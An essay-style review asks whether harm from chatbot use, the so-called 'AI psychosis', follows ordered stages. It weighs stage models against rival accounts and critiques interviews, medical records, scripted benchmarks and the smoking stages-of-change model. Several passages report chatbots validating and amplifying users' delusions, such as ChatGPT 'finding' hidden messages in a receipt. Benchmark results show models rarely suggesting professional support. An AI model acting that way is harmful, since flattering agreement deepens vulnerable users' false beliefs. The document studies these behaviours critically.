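# Testing whether harmful human-AI interactions follow ordered stages

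## What a stage model claims and what its rivals predict

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting what is likely to follow a user's words. Since about 2025, doctors and journalists have described users who developed delusions (fixed false beliefs) during long exchanges with a chatbot. A few cases ended in death. The press calls this "AI psychosis", after the psychiatric term for losing contact with reality, but it is not a diagnosis. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that in a given week about seven in 10,000 users write messages that show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) puts that at half a million people.

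Several researchers describe harm from chatbots as a sequence in which ordinary use leads to attachment, then to fixed false beliefs or dependence, and then to crisis. In a stage model like this, people pass through distinct states in a set order, and different causes drive each move. The model could be false even if chatbots do a great deal of harm.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general path: mundane use builds trust, the talk turns personal or philosophical, the user shares unusual ideas, the chatbot validates them, and the user becomes fixated. The paper calls this path "probabilistic rather than deterministic". It fits reasonably well with a case the paper recounts, in which a man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis used ChatGPT for his son's assignment and, during a three-week spiral, became convinced that he had invented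 a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He developed paranoia and severe anxiety, and he stopped sleeping and eating properly. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) divides a similar path into four phases, but any story can be divided into phases.

### What counts as a stage

A state is the condition a person is in at a given time, such as being certain of a false belief and closed to doubt. A stage is a state with a fixed place in a sequence. The order is the rule for which states come before others, and a transition is a move from one state to another between two points in time. Researchers can't observe states directly, so they infer them from markers, which are observable signs such as a message calling the chatbot sentient. Markers can mislead because people also write such messages as jokes or fiction, and a user who is wholly convinced may stop mentioning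 the belief. Everyone has a trajectory, the course of their use, beliefs and wellbeing over time, but researchers disagree about whether trajectories contain stages.

Health psychologists argued over the same question in the 1990s, about theories of how people quit smoking or change their diet. Weinstein, Rothman and Sutton (1998), in *Stage Theories of Health Behavior*, named four characteristics of a stage theory:

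1. a classification that defines the stages;
2. an order among them;
3. similar barriers to change for people in the same stage;
4. different barriers for people in different stages.

In *The Precaution Adoption Process Model*, Weinstein, Sandman and Blalock (2008) explain that a stage theory must define an ideal type for each stage, but it can hold even if few people match these types and the boundaries between stages blur. People usually pass through the stages in order, but they can fall back, or advance so fast that they effectively skip a stage. They need not spend a minimum time in any stage.

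A stage model therefore depends mainly on its claim that different barriers matter at different stages. In health psychology, a barrier keeps a person from something good for them, but in chatbot harm it is whatever still protects the user, perhaps a sceptical spouse or regular sleep. If the same things protected people at every point, one kind of help would suit everybody and there would be no reason to divide the process into stages.

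The point can be put as an equation. Theories without stages give each person a chance of moving that depends on a single weighted sum:

chance of moving = f(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + …)

Here the x's might be loneliness, hours of use and how readily the chatbot agrees. The function f turns the sum into a probability, and the weights b are the same for everyone. A stage theory needs a different set of weights for each transition. For example, loneliness might matter a lot for the move from ordinary use to attachment but not at all for the move from attachment to fixed belief, where lost sleep might matter more.

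Weinstein and Sandman's group found a pattern like this among homeowners in Columbus, Ohio, a city with high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. Among people undecided about testing their homes, 42% of those who received a video about the local risk moved closer to testing, compared with 19% of those who did not. Among people who had already decided to test, the video made almost no difference (10% compared with 8%).

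Success with radon testing, however, does not support a stage theory of chatbot harm. Weinstein and colleagues restrict their model to deliberate steps, excluding habits that build up gradually and the start of risky behaviour, such as a teenager's first cigarette. A slide into delusion looks more like these excluded cases than like ordering a test kit. The four criteria still define what a stage theory of chatbot harm would have to show.

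### A weak claim and a strong one

People who speak of stages may be making only the weak claim that some signs usually appear earlier than others, for example that affection for the chatbot tends to show up before talk of a secret mission. The strong claim is that each state is distinct and must precede the next.

The weak claim is almost guaranteed to hold, because anything that grows gradually will produce mild signs before severe ones. A fever passes 38 degrees on its way to 40, but that doesn't make 38 degrees a stage with its own causes.

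The strong claim goes beyond even the 1998 criteria, which describe a usual order, not a compulsory one. It is also much easier to refute, since one well-documented user who reached a fixed delusion without the supposed earlier state would be enough. But if a stage has no minimum length, a defender of the claim can always reply that the user passed through it quickly. To rule out that reply, researchers have to specify in advance the shortest time in a stage that would count, and keep records detailed enough to detect it.

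Hindsight makes the strong claim look more convincing than it should. Psychiatrists call the early signs that inevitably come before an illness a "prodrome", and *Can We Predict Psychosis Outside the Clinical High-Risk State?* points out that this is usually a retrospective concept. When researchers instead start with people who have warning signs and follow them forward, about 22% of those who meet the criteria for high risk develop psychosis within three years. Only about a third of the rest lose the high-risk signs in the years that follow. Someone who interviewed only the 22% would hear about a step on the way to psychosis, even though most people with the same signs did not develop it within three years.

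The distinction matters in practice because some safeguards depend on timing. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that their final phase, when the user proposes to act on the delusion, may be a chatbot's last opportunity to "break the cycle". A warning timed to a stage will miss users who never pass through it and interrupt many others who were never going to get worse. Other safeguards could work whether or not stages exist, such as the break prompts and sleep nudges that Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend when use becomes very intense.

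### Five rival accounts

None of the rivals rests on much data yet. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. Still, each rival has some merit and can explain the man with the formula.

**One scale of severity.** The man may simply have got a little worse every day. On this view, researchers have divided a single quantity, something like loss of contact with reality, into "stages". Sutton, in *Stages*, calls such arbitrary segments of a continuous variable "pseudostages". Arbitrary time limits are one warning sign. In the best-known model of quitting smoking, a person moves from "action" to "maintenance" after six months, and a different limit would sort the same people differently. The four-phase model of AI psychosis, which served as a template for scripted conversations, allots exactly three turns to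 each phase.

*Initiatives to Motivate Change*, a review of behaviour-change theories, acknowledges that a continuum is a simpler framework than a series of stages. The continuum also has support in psychiatry, where *En attendant Godot* argues for treating psychosis as a spectrum rather than a sharply bounded disease. It is also harder to rule out than it first appears. Suppose that warning users about chatbot flattery helps early on but not later. That looks like a stage effect, but a continuum model with a single equation could also explain it if the later users already knew about flattery and had nothing left to learn. Researchers would have to measure what users already knew before they could attribute the difference to stages.

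In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop, borrowing the psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. In their account, the user voices a suspicion and the chatbot validates it. The user grows more confident and makes a stronger statement, which the chatbot then uses as part of the text from which it generates its next reply.

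A toy calculation shows how this can happen without stages. Suppose a user holds a belief with conviction u, the chatbot endorses it with strength b × u, and the user's next conviction is a times that endorsement. Each round then multiplies u by a × b. Over ten rounds, conviction grows 2.6-fold if a × b is 1.1 and falls to about a third if it is 0.9. An observer of the growing case would see a quiet period followed by a steep climb and might well call them phases, even though the same rule applies throughout. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fit chat logs with a more realistic version in which the influence of each message also fades with time.

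Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each to show that the loop can run. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch, and another played the chatbot. A third rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. Paranoia on either side predicted paranoia in the other side's next message. The simulation is evidence about how language models respond to each other, but it provides little evidence about how a person's beliefs change, because the "users" were software and the researchers had instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also propose guardrails that tighten when a system detects signs of vulnerability, which would not require knowing the user's stage.

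Augustin and colleagues offer a more detailed account of the chatbot's half of the loop, which they call the "amplification spiral". Three tendencies may converge in it. The chatbot mirrors the user's wording, validates without challenge (sycophancy), and goes well beyond agreement by building new material out of the user's own history and ideas. In an example of the third tendency, a user asked ChatGPT to search a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages, and it claimed to find references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. Augustin and colleagues present the spiral as a hypothesis about process and state that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Despite its name, the spiral can also weaken, for instance when the user stops using the chatbot for a week.

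**Several separate routes**

The reported cases have different starting points. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) lists earlier psychotic or mood disorders, stimulant use, isolation and disrupted sleep, but also people with no psychiatric history. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, sorts cases by the chatbot's role in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026). The chatbot may be a catalyst that sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, an amplifier of existing symptoms, a co-author of a story that pushes the user towards risky acts, or merely the object of a delusion. Torous considers the catalyst role very rare.

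His example of an amplifier is a patient who is managing a known illness well until a chatbot romance keeps them awake all night. They withdraw from other people and get worse. This patient becomes attached early, while the man with the formula might never have felt any attachment. Averaging the two cases would produce a sequence that neither person followed. Augustin and colleagues expect the amplifier and catalyst pathways to differ in their course and in what helps. A model can also combine pathways with stages. *Mechanisms of AI-Induced Psychosis*, a preprint, proposes four universal stages plus three escalation phases specific to each pathway. Anyone testing that proposal would have to look for order within each pathway.

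**Sudden onset.** Some people may go from ordinary use to delusion with nothing in between. *Targeting the Roots of Psychosis* cites the ABC Study, which found a prodromal phase before 70% of psychoses but not the other 30%. *Bridging the phenomenological gap between predictive basic-symptoms and attenuated positive symptoms* describes delusions or hallucinations that last less than seven days and go away on their own, although it puts the usual lead-up to a first psychotic episode at several years. When no prodrome is recorded, there may still have been one that nobody noticed or remembered. Dated messages could help reveal it if the user was writing to the chatbot at the time.

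One rival explanation is **an illness already under way**. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio, television and satellites, and *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes the chatbot cases as "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology". In the Harvard Gazette, Torous gives the example of a person developing schizophrenia who becomes suspicious and decides that the chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, the schizophrenia would probably still develop.

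This rival may be the most difficult for anyone who studies chat logs, because it allows for a real order. Vague worry could come first, then suspicion, then a delusion about the chatbot, all driven by the illness. Causation could also run both ways. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it plausible that early symptoms lead to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the symptoms worse. Chancellor, a researcher interviewed for Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, likewise thinks that AI can set off a downward spiral without creating the biological conditions for it.

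### What each account predicts

Most of these accounts predict that mild signs will appear before severe ones, so finding that order will not tell us which account is right. How people respond to help is more informative. Weinstein and colleagues regard experiments that compare help matched to a person's stage with mismatched help as perhaps the best way to test a stage theory. In the table, the entries on help for the stage model and the single scale follow the health-psychology literature, and most of the others are inferences from how each account works.

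| Account | Skipped states | Reversals | Time spent in a state | Same help at different points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage model (strong claim) | None, except passages too quick to record | Possible, but a new advance must go through the states in order | No minimum; long stays while a barrier holds | Works at the matching stage and does little at others |
| One scale of severity | Only apparent, when someone worsens a lot between two measurements | Possible anywhere on the scale | Changes whenever researchers move the cut-offs | Benefits people at every point, less where little remains to change |
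| Feedback loop | Likely when exchanges are intense | Likely after a break, or when the chatbot stops agreeing | Depends on the pace and content of the exchange | Anything that weakens the loop helps at every point |
| Separate routes | Regular, with different gaps on each route | Vary by route | Varies by route | Depends on the route more than on the point reached |
| Sudden onset | Normal, because there are no states in between | Possible, sometimes within days | Almost none between ordinary use and delusion | No warning state for early help to target; help after onset can still work |
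| Illness already under way | Depend on the illness, whatever the chatbot use | Follow remission or treatment of the illness | Follows the illness, sometimes over years, and may begin before any chatbot use | Restricting the chatbot does little at any point; treating the illness helps |

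## Interviews, case records and scripted conversations behind the proposed AI stages

The researchers who proposed stages of chatbot harm worked mostly from press reports and from interviews with people who already had experiences to describe, sometimes using an older model of illness or romance as a guide. They did not follow users from their first message to see who would get worse.

### Sequences from press reports and interviews

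Au Yeung and colleagues describe the most explicit sequence for delusions. First, a user who is somewhat lonely, curious or anxious asks the chatbot for help with an everyday task. The conversation then becomes more personal, and the user tries out early delusional ideas and looks for agreement. Next, the beliefs become firmer while the user withdraws from other people and makes the chatbot their only confidant. Finally, the user proposes to act on the beliefs and asks for practical help.

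The evidence behind these phases is thin, and Au Yeung and colleagues present them as a proposal. The cases they cite come largely from a review by Morrin and colleagues, who gathered 17 possible cases from the media without clinical validation. Press coverage is also a poor source of cases that stopped early, because reporters have little reason to write about someone who had one strange conversation with ChatGPT and no further trouble.

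Morrin's group sorted the cases by theme: spiritual or messianic awakening, belief in a sentient or godlike AI, and romantic or emotional dependence. Nothing about these themes implies that one leads to another. Au Yeung and colleagues added the order because many cases seemed to start with harmless use and gradually get worse, but that pattern would also fit a single scale of severity.

Researchers disagree about where attachment belongs in the order. Several place it before fixed false beliefs. Au Yeung and colleagues put it in the third phase, when the beliefs are already hardening, and write only that it "may form" then. Morrin's group treats it as a separate kind of case. Researchers have to choose one of these versions before testing the order, because the same chat log could support one and contradict another.

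In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied attachment by interviewing 16 people who had a romance with a chatbot when they were 18 to 25. They describe four stages. The relationship forms because the user is lonely, stressed or curious. It deepens because the companion is always available and asks for little in return. It dissolves when the companion loses its memory of the user or stops being enough. After that, the user either goes back or comes to see the chatbot as something else, such as free therapy.

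Ten of the 16 were still in the relationship at the time of the study. Seven had broken up with their companion at some point, and five of those seven had gone back. Going back doesn't rule out a stage model, since Weinstein and colleagues allow for it. But the proposed fourth stage covers both returning and moving on, so hardly anything a person does after a breakup could count against the model.

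The study comes closer than the other interview studies to supporting a stage theory, because participants gave different reasons for starting, continuing and stopping. But some of these reasons overlap. One student began talking to his companion to cope with exam stress and lost interest when the exams were over. Another man returned after about a year away "because I was lonely, I guess", and loneliness was also a common reason for starting. A single need that rises and falls would explain both cases without any stages.

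The romances also developed at very different speeds. One woman kept declaring her love for three or four days before the chatbot accepted. One man would announce that they were going to have an intimate conversation, and the chatbot would agree.

Only a few of the accounts touch on the move from attachment to false belief, which matters most for the harm sequence. Four of the 16 participants wondered whether they might one day share a reality with their companion, in this life or after death, or firmly believed they would. One was cycling home in tears when he thought he heard something and stopped to look around in case his companion had come to find him. He was already attached by then, so his account fits the proposed order. The other 12 had also had a romance with a chatbot, but Chen and Hiniker do not count them among those who held such beliefs. Most participants thought the relationship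 had been good for them overall.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, took their stages from Knapp's model, a well-known account of how human relationships develop. The model has five stages in which two people grow closer and five in which they grow apart. They interviewed 18 users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI and fitted the interviews to three stages: initial interaction and experimentation, escalation, and bonding. All three come from the first half of Knapp's model. The researchers had recruited only active users, so the sample was unlikely to include people whose relationships with a companion had broken down.

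Fitting interviews to an existing model shows that the model can accommodate them, which is weak evidence for the model. Yuan and colleagues did, however, code the interviews for themes before using Knapp's model to interpret them, and one theme, social isolation, spanned all three stages. They used the interviews to help explain their statistical results and did not present them as generalisable.

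For their statistical results, Yuan and colleagues compared 1,984 Replika users on Reddit with matched groups of other Reddit users over the year before and the year after each Replika user's first post in a Replika forum. Language that suggested loneliness or suicidal thoughts increased more among the Replika users. The comparison gives only one before-and-after difference for each outcome, so it can't show whether a person changed in steps or gradually. The dated posts might show this.

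In *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through a delusional spiral, a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms them. Participants often began with practical tasks and moved on to emotional support, role play or intense work with the chatbot on a technical project or a sweeping theory. Several came to see the chatbot as sentient or alive. Some acted on their new beliefs, for instance by pursuing patents or contacting outsiders. Reported harms included lost sleep, lost money and strained relationships.

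Yang and colleagues report these as themes, not as a fixed sequence. Only some participants described a romantic or other attachment, which they had not originally sought. If the others formed no attachment, they are exceptions to any model in which attachment must come before delusion, but they may have formed one and not mentioned it. On the study's poster, *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, the researchers call for a clearer name than "psychosis" for what they consider "a heterogeneous set of experiences". The poster also quotes a participant whose chatbot use continued past the point where the stage models end, and who won't stop "because I'm too productive with them".

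### What looking back can show

Interviews are a sensible way to begin because they turn up states that nobody had thought to measure and can uncover exceptions to a proposed order. They are much weaker as evidence that a sequence exists.

Memory is part of the problem. Someone who has recovered from a delusion knows what happened later, and may remember an evening of flattery as the first step even though it seemed unimportant at the time. Yuan and colleagues mention recall bias as a weakness of earlier interviews and surveys on chatbots.

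Dated messages partly solve this problem. Chen and Hiniker invited participants to post screenshots of key moments from their chats on an online board. Twelve did so, and a thirteenth shared a full log instead. But the 12 chose the moments themselves, and the prompts could also shape their answers. One prompt asked participants to complete a sentence about a milestone conversation after which they had started to see the companion as one thing "rather than just" another, so anyone who completed it as written described a before and an after. Chen and Hiniker did allow participants to reword or skip the prompts.

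The interview questions had a similar effect. Chen and Hiniker asked how the relationship began, how it developed, how the participant maintained it and, if it had ended, how it ended. The stages in their results follow almost the same order. The arc could still be accurate, since relationships do have a beginning and sometimes an end, but the same questions would produce an arc even for someone whose use only rose and fell with the exam timetable. The stages of grief also go back to interviews, which the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross held with dying patients.

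The choice of whom to interview can mislead even more. Suppose that 1,000,000 people use a chatbot, 100,000 become attached to it, and 100 come to serious harm, 90 of them after becoming attached.

| | Came to harm | Did not come to harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became attached | 90 | 99,910 | 100,000 |
| Never became attached | 10 | 899,990 | 900,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

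A researcher who interviews the 100 harmed users will hear about attachment from 90% of them and may well conclude that attachment is a stage on the way to harm. A researcher who follows the 100,000 attached users will see the same 90 people come to harm, which is 0.09%. Both percentages are correct, but they differ because the first is a share of harmed users and the second is a share of attached users.

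Attachment is still a strong risk factor in this example. Among users who never became attached, 10 in 900,000 came to harm, or about 0.0011%, so the 0.09% risk for attached users is about 81 times as high. But attachment predicts harm poorly, since a warning shown to every attached user would reach about 1,111 people for each one who later came to harm. Interviews with harmed users alone cannot produce the 0.09% or the ratio of 81, because both depend on users who came to no harm and were not interviewed.

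Attachment could be associated with a risk 81 times as high without being a stage, because lonely people might be more likely both to become attached and to develop delusions, with attachment itself contributing nothing. The ten users who came to harm without any attachment refute the strong claim that harm requires it.

A small study could easily miss cases that skip the attachment stage. If one case in ten skips it, the chance that nine randomly chosen cases all include it is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. A researcher would need 29 interviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one case that skips it.

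### Which came first in the medical records

Medical records depend less on what a patient remembers years later, because clinicians write their notes during treatment. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. The notes ran from December 2022 to April 2026. The researchers looked for AI-related words, kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, and read the matching notes by hand.

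That left 73 patients. In 28 of them, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, which is how the study defines AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions that involved AI but no documented chatbot use. The other 17 had used AI for something neutral, such as finding recipes.

Of the 28 patients with AI psychosis, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of the neutral users. The 61% doesn't show that chatbot use came before the illness, because Bergson and colleagues counted an episode as the first if the AI use appeared in the notes from a patient's first psychiatric presentation with psychotic symptoms. Symptoms can begin long before a patient reaches care. Most of the 28 had also received psychiatric care before. Twenty-four had a history of outpatient treatment, and 16 had previously stayed in a psychiatric hospital.

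The study's other classification is more informative about order. Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 cases using the categories Torous and colleagues had proposed. In 18 cases the chatbot was an amplifier of existing symptoms, in six the object of a delusion, and in three a catalyst of new symptoms. One case fitted none of the categories.

The 17 first episodes and the 18 amplifier cases come from the same 28 people, so at least seven patients belong to both groups. The raters judged that these patients already had symptoms when the chatbot made them worse, even though this was their first episode. At most three of the 17 can have been catalyst cases. Going by the charts, some symptoms usually came before the chatbot's contribution.

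Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggested a reason for this to Psychiatric News in *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The start of psychosis is confusing, she said, and people are "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing. Someone who turns to a chatbot for answers starts in the middle of the supposed sequence, because their strange experiences began before any attachment to the chatbot.

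A first psychosis that appears during chatbot use can also have an earlier trigger. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions during chatbot use. She had a history of depression and anxiety, took a prescription stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and had a 36-hour sleep deficit before the chatbot use. Sleep loss, the stimulant, the chatbot or a combination of these could have started the process.

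Charts also have gaps. A note shows when a clinician wrote about the chatbot, which may be weeks after it began to matter to the patient, and many clinicians may never have asked about chatbot use. Clinicians who see a patient with a first psychosis may ask more questions than those who have known the patient for years, and that alone could raise the share of first episodes. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that how cases were identified may have biased their results, and that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

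None of the 28 patients fell into the co-author category, the one closest to a delusional spiral, but raters would have had trouble recognising a spiral from clinicians' notes without seeing the messages. Bergson and colleagues recommend prospective studies that include chat logs.

It's also unclear how typical Vanderbilt is. According to Psychiatric News, clinicians there examined the records after they noticed a rise in patients with AI-related delusions. Torous, who works in Boston, told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of such patients but it never came. The Vanderbilt figure is about one in 7,700 people already receiving mental health care. Even if the charts dated every event exactly, 28 people would be too few to compare the causes of several transitions.

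### Scripts with the stages written in

Real cases are rare and hard to observe, so several groups have simulated them. They usually write the user's messages in advance, send them to a chatbot one at a time, and grade the replies.

Au Yeung and colleagues built their four phases into a test called psychosis-bench, which has eight stories, each in two versions. In the explicit version the user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly, and in the implicit one the user hides them behind requests that look harmless. Every conversation has 12 user messages, three for each phase. Au Yeung, a clinician, wrote and validated the scripts.

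The researchers ran the scripts on eight models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, grade the replies. The average score was 0.91 on a scale from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (amplifies it). Claude Sonnet 4 did best with 0.26, GPT-5 scored 0.42, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst with 1.34. The models suggested professional or other support in only 37% of the turns where it was appropriate, and never did so in 51 of the 128 conversations. The models performed worse on the implicit versions of the scripts, which suggests that a user who doesn't sound delusional may get less protection.

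These results are useful evidence about chatbots, but not about whether users go through the four phases, because the scripted user goes through them whatever the chatbot replies. Even if Claude Sonnet 4 skilfully challenged an emerging delusion in its sixth reply, the seventh message would still be written as if the user's belief had hardened. A real user might have calmed down, become angry or closed the app.

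Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach on a much larger scale in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*. They started from 18 reported cases, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide, and varied the user's age, gender, income and circumstances to produce 2,160 scenarios. They took the order of events from existing models of how each condition progresses, with three stages for suicide, five for homicide and four for each of the others. GPT-5 then wrote three to five user messages for every stage.

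In one addiction scenario, a young girl called Mia first tells the chatbot about her puppy. Later she calls it her secret best friend, then she is late for ballet because she would rather practise with the chatbot, and finally she is crying and shaking because it doesn't answer. The scenario is scripted, so the chatbot's replies can't change whether Mia is late for ballet.

The borrowed clinical models describe a less regular progression than the scripts do. In the psychosis model, people in the first stage have a 6% risk of developing the illness and people in the fourth have a 49% risk, yet every scripted user with psychosis reaches the fourth stage. In the depression and anorexia models, the third stage is partial recovery, with some symptoms remaining, whereas the researchers describe scripts in which symptoms intensify as the conversation goes on. Any clinical evidence for these models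 concerns the illnesses, not the course of conversations with a chatbot.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran the scenarios on four models, producing 157,054 pairs of messages and replies. GPT-5-mini rated 53% of the replies it graded as improving the user's situation and 37% as making it worse. It was given a description of each scenario, including the expected outcome, but not the earlier conversation.

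The models generally did better as the crisis became more obvious. Excluding neutral replies, the share of replies that helped rose from 52% in the first stage to 65% in the fourth. GPT-5 helped in 76% of its first-stage replies and 93% of its fourth-stage replies. If people do pass through something like these stages, chatbots are weakest early on, when help might prevent the most harm.

The average then drops to 49% in the fifth stage, but only the homicide scripts have a fifth stage, and homicide was one of the conditions the models handled worst overall. At least part of the drop may therefore come from the subject rather than the stage. Real data would have the same problem if the people who reach a late stage differ from those who never do.

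*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) uses a single script in which a fictional user sends one message a day for 30 days. He begins with stress at work and a question about online privacy, and by the tenth day he is asking whether someone is targeting people like him. Over the next three days he wonders about his friends, coworkers and family. Fifteen models received the same 30 messages, and four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated the user as someone who might be unwell.

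Claude Haiku 4.5 began to treat the conversation as a clinical matter on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on day 6. The two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14, but neither ever recommended that the user step away from the chatbot. Six other models did not treat the conversation as clinical until day 21 or later, and Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did. Although Claude Haiku 4.5 was the earliest, Sterna and colleagues criticise it for treating ambiguous experiences as illness too early and pushing the user away.

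The four "trajectories" in the study describe changes in the chatbots rather than in the user. Claude Opus 4.1 changed its approach abruptly on day 21, the GPT-5.1 models drifted gradually, and Claude Opus 3 went back and forth. All of them received identical messages, so the differences can't have come from the user. A sudden change of tone in a real chat log might likewise come from the chatbot, and a researcher could mistake it for the user's transition to a new stage.

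Sterna and colleagues argue that their script is realistic because psychosis most often begins gradually. That may be true of the overall direction, but they chose the details, including that the user suspects his coworkers before his family. The messages also become more disturbed as the conversation gets longer, so the design can't separate a model's reaction to the content from its reaction to the length. The researchers warn that their results apply to this one scripted conversation and not to the models' behaviour in general.

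Scores like these date quickly. The newest OpenAI and Google models in that test are GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which took until day 26, and both companies have since released newer ones. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which the later GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional premises, while GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises a separate test of three versions of ChatGPT. GPT-5 did better than the free version that most people use, but all three still gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers at high rates. Even a perfect score would not answer the question about users.

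A simulated user who reacts to the chatbot improves on a fixed script. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, built 15 simulated patients with alcohol problems and put them through 369 therapy sessions with six AI systems. Each patient is a language model with a changing inner state, such as a level of hopelessness that can rise or fall after every reply. Unlike Mia, these patients can get better. But the designers set the rules for how hopelessness responds to a reply, so if the patients always lost hope before they relapsed, that order might reflect the rules and not how people behave. Steenstra and colleagues point out that no study has shown that sessions with role-played patients can predict harm to real ones, even in the training of human therapists.

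## What tests of the stages-of-change model found

Most accounts of chatbot harm are less than two years old, but health psychologists have argued for decades about the transtheoretical model, better known as the "stages of change". James Prochaska, Carlo DiClemente and colleagues began developing it in 1977 by combining ideas from several theories of psychotherapy, and a well-known version appeared in 1983. It describes how people give up a harmful habit, whereas the chatbot models describe how people get into trouble, so its results don't transfer directly. Still, its critics found faults that any set of stages could have, many of them in the definitions.

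### How the model sorts smokers

A smoker's stage depends on their answers to a few questions about intentions, past attempts to quit and dates. The table gives the usual rules, as described by Sutton and in *An evaluation study of a gender-specific smoking cessation program*, an account of a programme for women in Hong Kong.

| Stage | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| Precontemplation | Smokers who are not seriously considering quitting within the next six months |
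| Contemplation | Smokers who are seriously considering it within six months but don't meet both conditions for preparation |
| Preparation | Smokers who are seriously considering quitting within 30 days and have made an attempt lasting at least 24 hours in the past year |
| Action | Ex-smokers who stopped less than six months ago |
| Maintenance | Ex-smokers who stopped at least six months ago |

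People can fall back from the last two stages, and may repeat the stages several times before they stop for good. *The Transtheoretical Model of Health Behavior Change* (Prochaska and Velicer, 1997) adds a sixth stage, termination, for people who no longer feel any temptation. It gives a rule of thumb that 40% of people with a risky habit are in precontemplation, 40% in contemplation and 20% in preparation.

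The model also lists ten "processes of change", such as learning about the harm or avoiding places that prompt a cigarette, and different processes are supposed to matter at different stages. If so, a doctor who gave every smoker the same advice would waste much of it. This claim could make the model a stage theory as Weinstein and colleagues define it, since their definition requires different barriers at different stages. But Sutton says one of the model's main problems is that it doesn't clearly specify which variables influence which transition. Without that, researchers can't say in advance which results would contradict the model.

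### Changing stage by the calendar

Suppose a smoker who tried to quit last winter decides in spring to stop for good on 1 September. Under the model's rules, she spends most of the summer in contemplation. On 2 August, 30 days before her quit date, she enters preparation, although she hasn't changed her mind, learned anything or smoked any less. If she succeeds, she will move from action to maintenance around the beginning of March, again without doing anything different that day.

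Because of limits like these, Sutton suspects that the model's stages are pseudostages. Rewording the question from "seriously thinking of quitting" to "planning to quit" can also change how many people are placed in each stage.

*Measuring Stages of Change* (2013), an essay assessing criticisms of the model, accepts the criticisms of the rules for sorting people into stages but still holds that readiness to change is better viewed as stages than as a continuum. These positions are compatible, because stages could exist even if the rules identify them badly. But many studies sorted smokers by these rules, and anyone who rejects the rules can't rely heavily on those studies.

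A defender of the model could also treat the limits as conventions. Doctors speak of stage 1 and stage 2 high blood pressure without assuming that the cause changes at the boundary. Such stages can help doctors decide whom to treat first, but they are cut-offs on one scale of severity, which is the rival account.

### Intention, history and time under one label

Whether a smoker is in the preparation stage depends on what they intend, what they did in the past year and how soon they mean to act. Littell and Girvin reviewed the model in 2002 and concluded that its stages were "not mutually exclusive". They found "scant evidence of sequential movement through discrete stages".

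The stage definitions combine intentions, past behaviour and time, which has odd results. As Sutton points out, a smoker who has never tried to quit can't be in preparation, so no one can be in that stage before a first attempt. People can also move backwards just because time passes. If a smoker's only recent attempt was on 10 June, she drops from preparation to contemplation a year later, even if she means to quit next week. Under one set of rules for breast screening, a woman can jump from contemplation to maintenance simply by forming an intention to have a scan. A researcher who found skipped stages or reversals in data like these could not tell whether they came from people's behaviour or from the definitions.

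Different ways of measuring the stages also disagree. Sutton describes a study that compared a set of rules for assigning people to stages with a "ladder" on which smokers mark how ready they are to quit. Of the people the rules placed in precontemplation, 49% chose a rung that counts as contemplation. The URICA, a 32-item questionnaire, gives everyone a separate score for each of four stages. Discrete stages should not overlap, but people who score high on one stage tend to score high on its neighbours. Scores for contemplation and maintenance also rise together, although those two stages are not adjacent.

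People also do not always fall in the same stage when researchers repeat the questions a short time later. In the smoking studies Sutton cites, agreement beyond chance ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sutton (2001), in *Back to the drawing board*, also noted serious problems with the measures used for alcohol and drugs.

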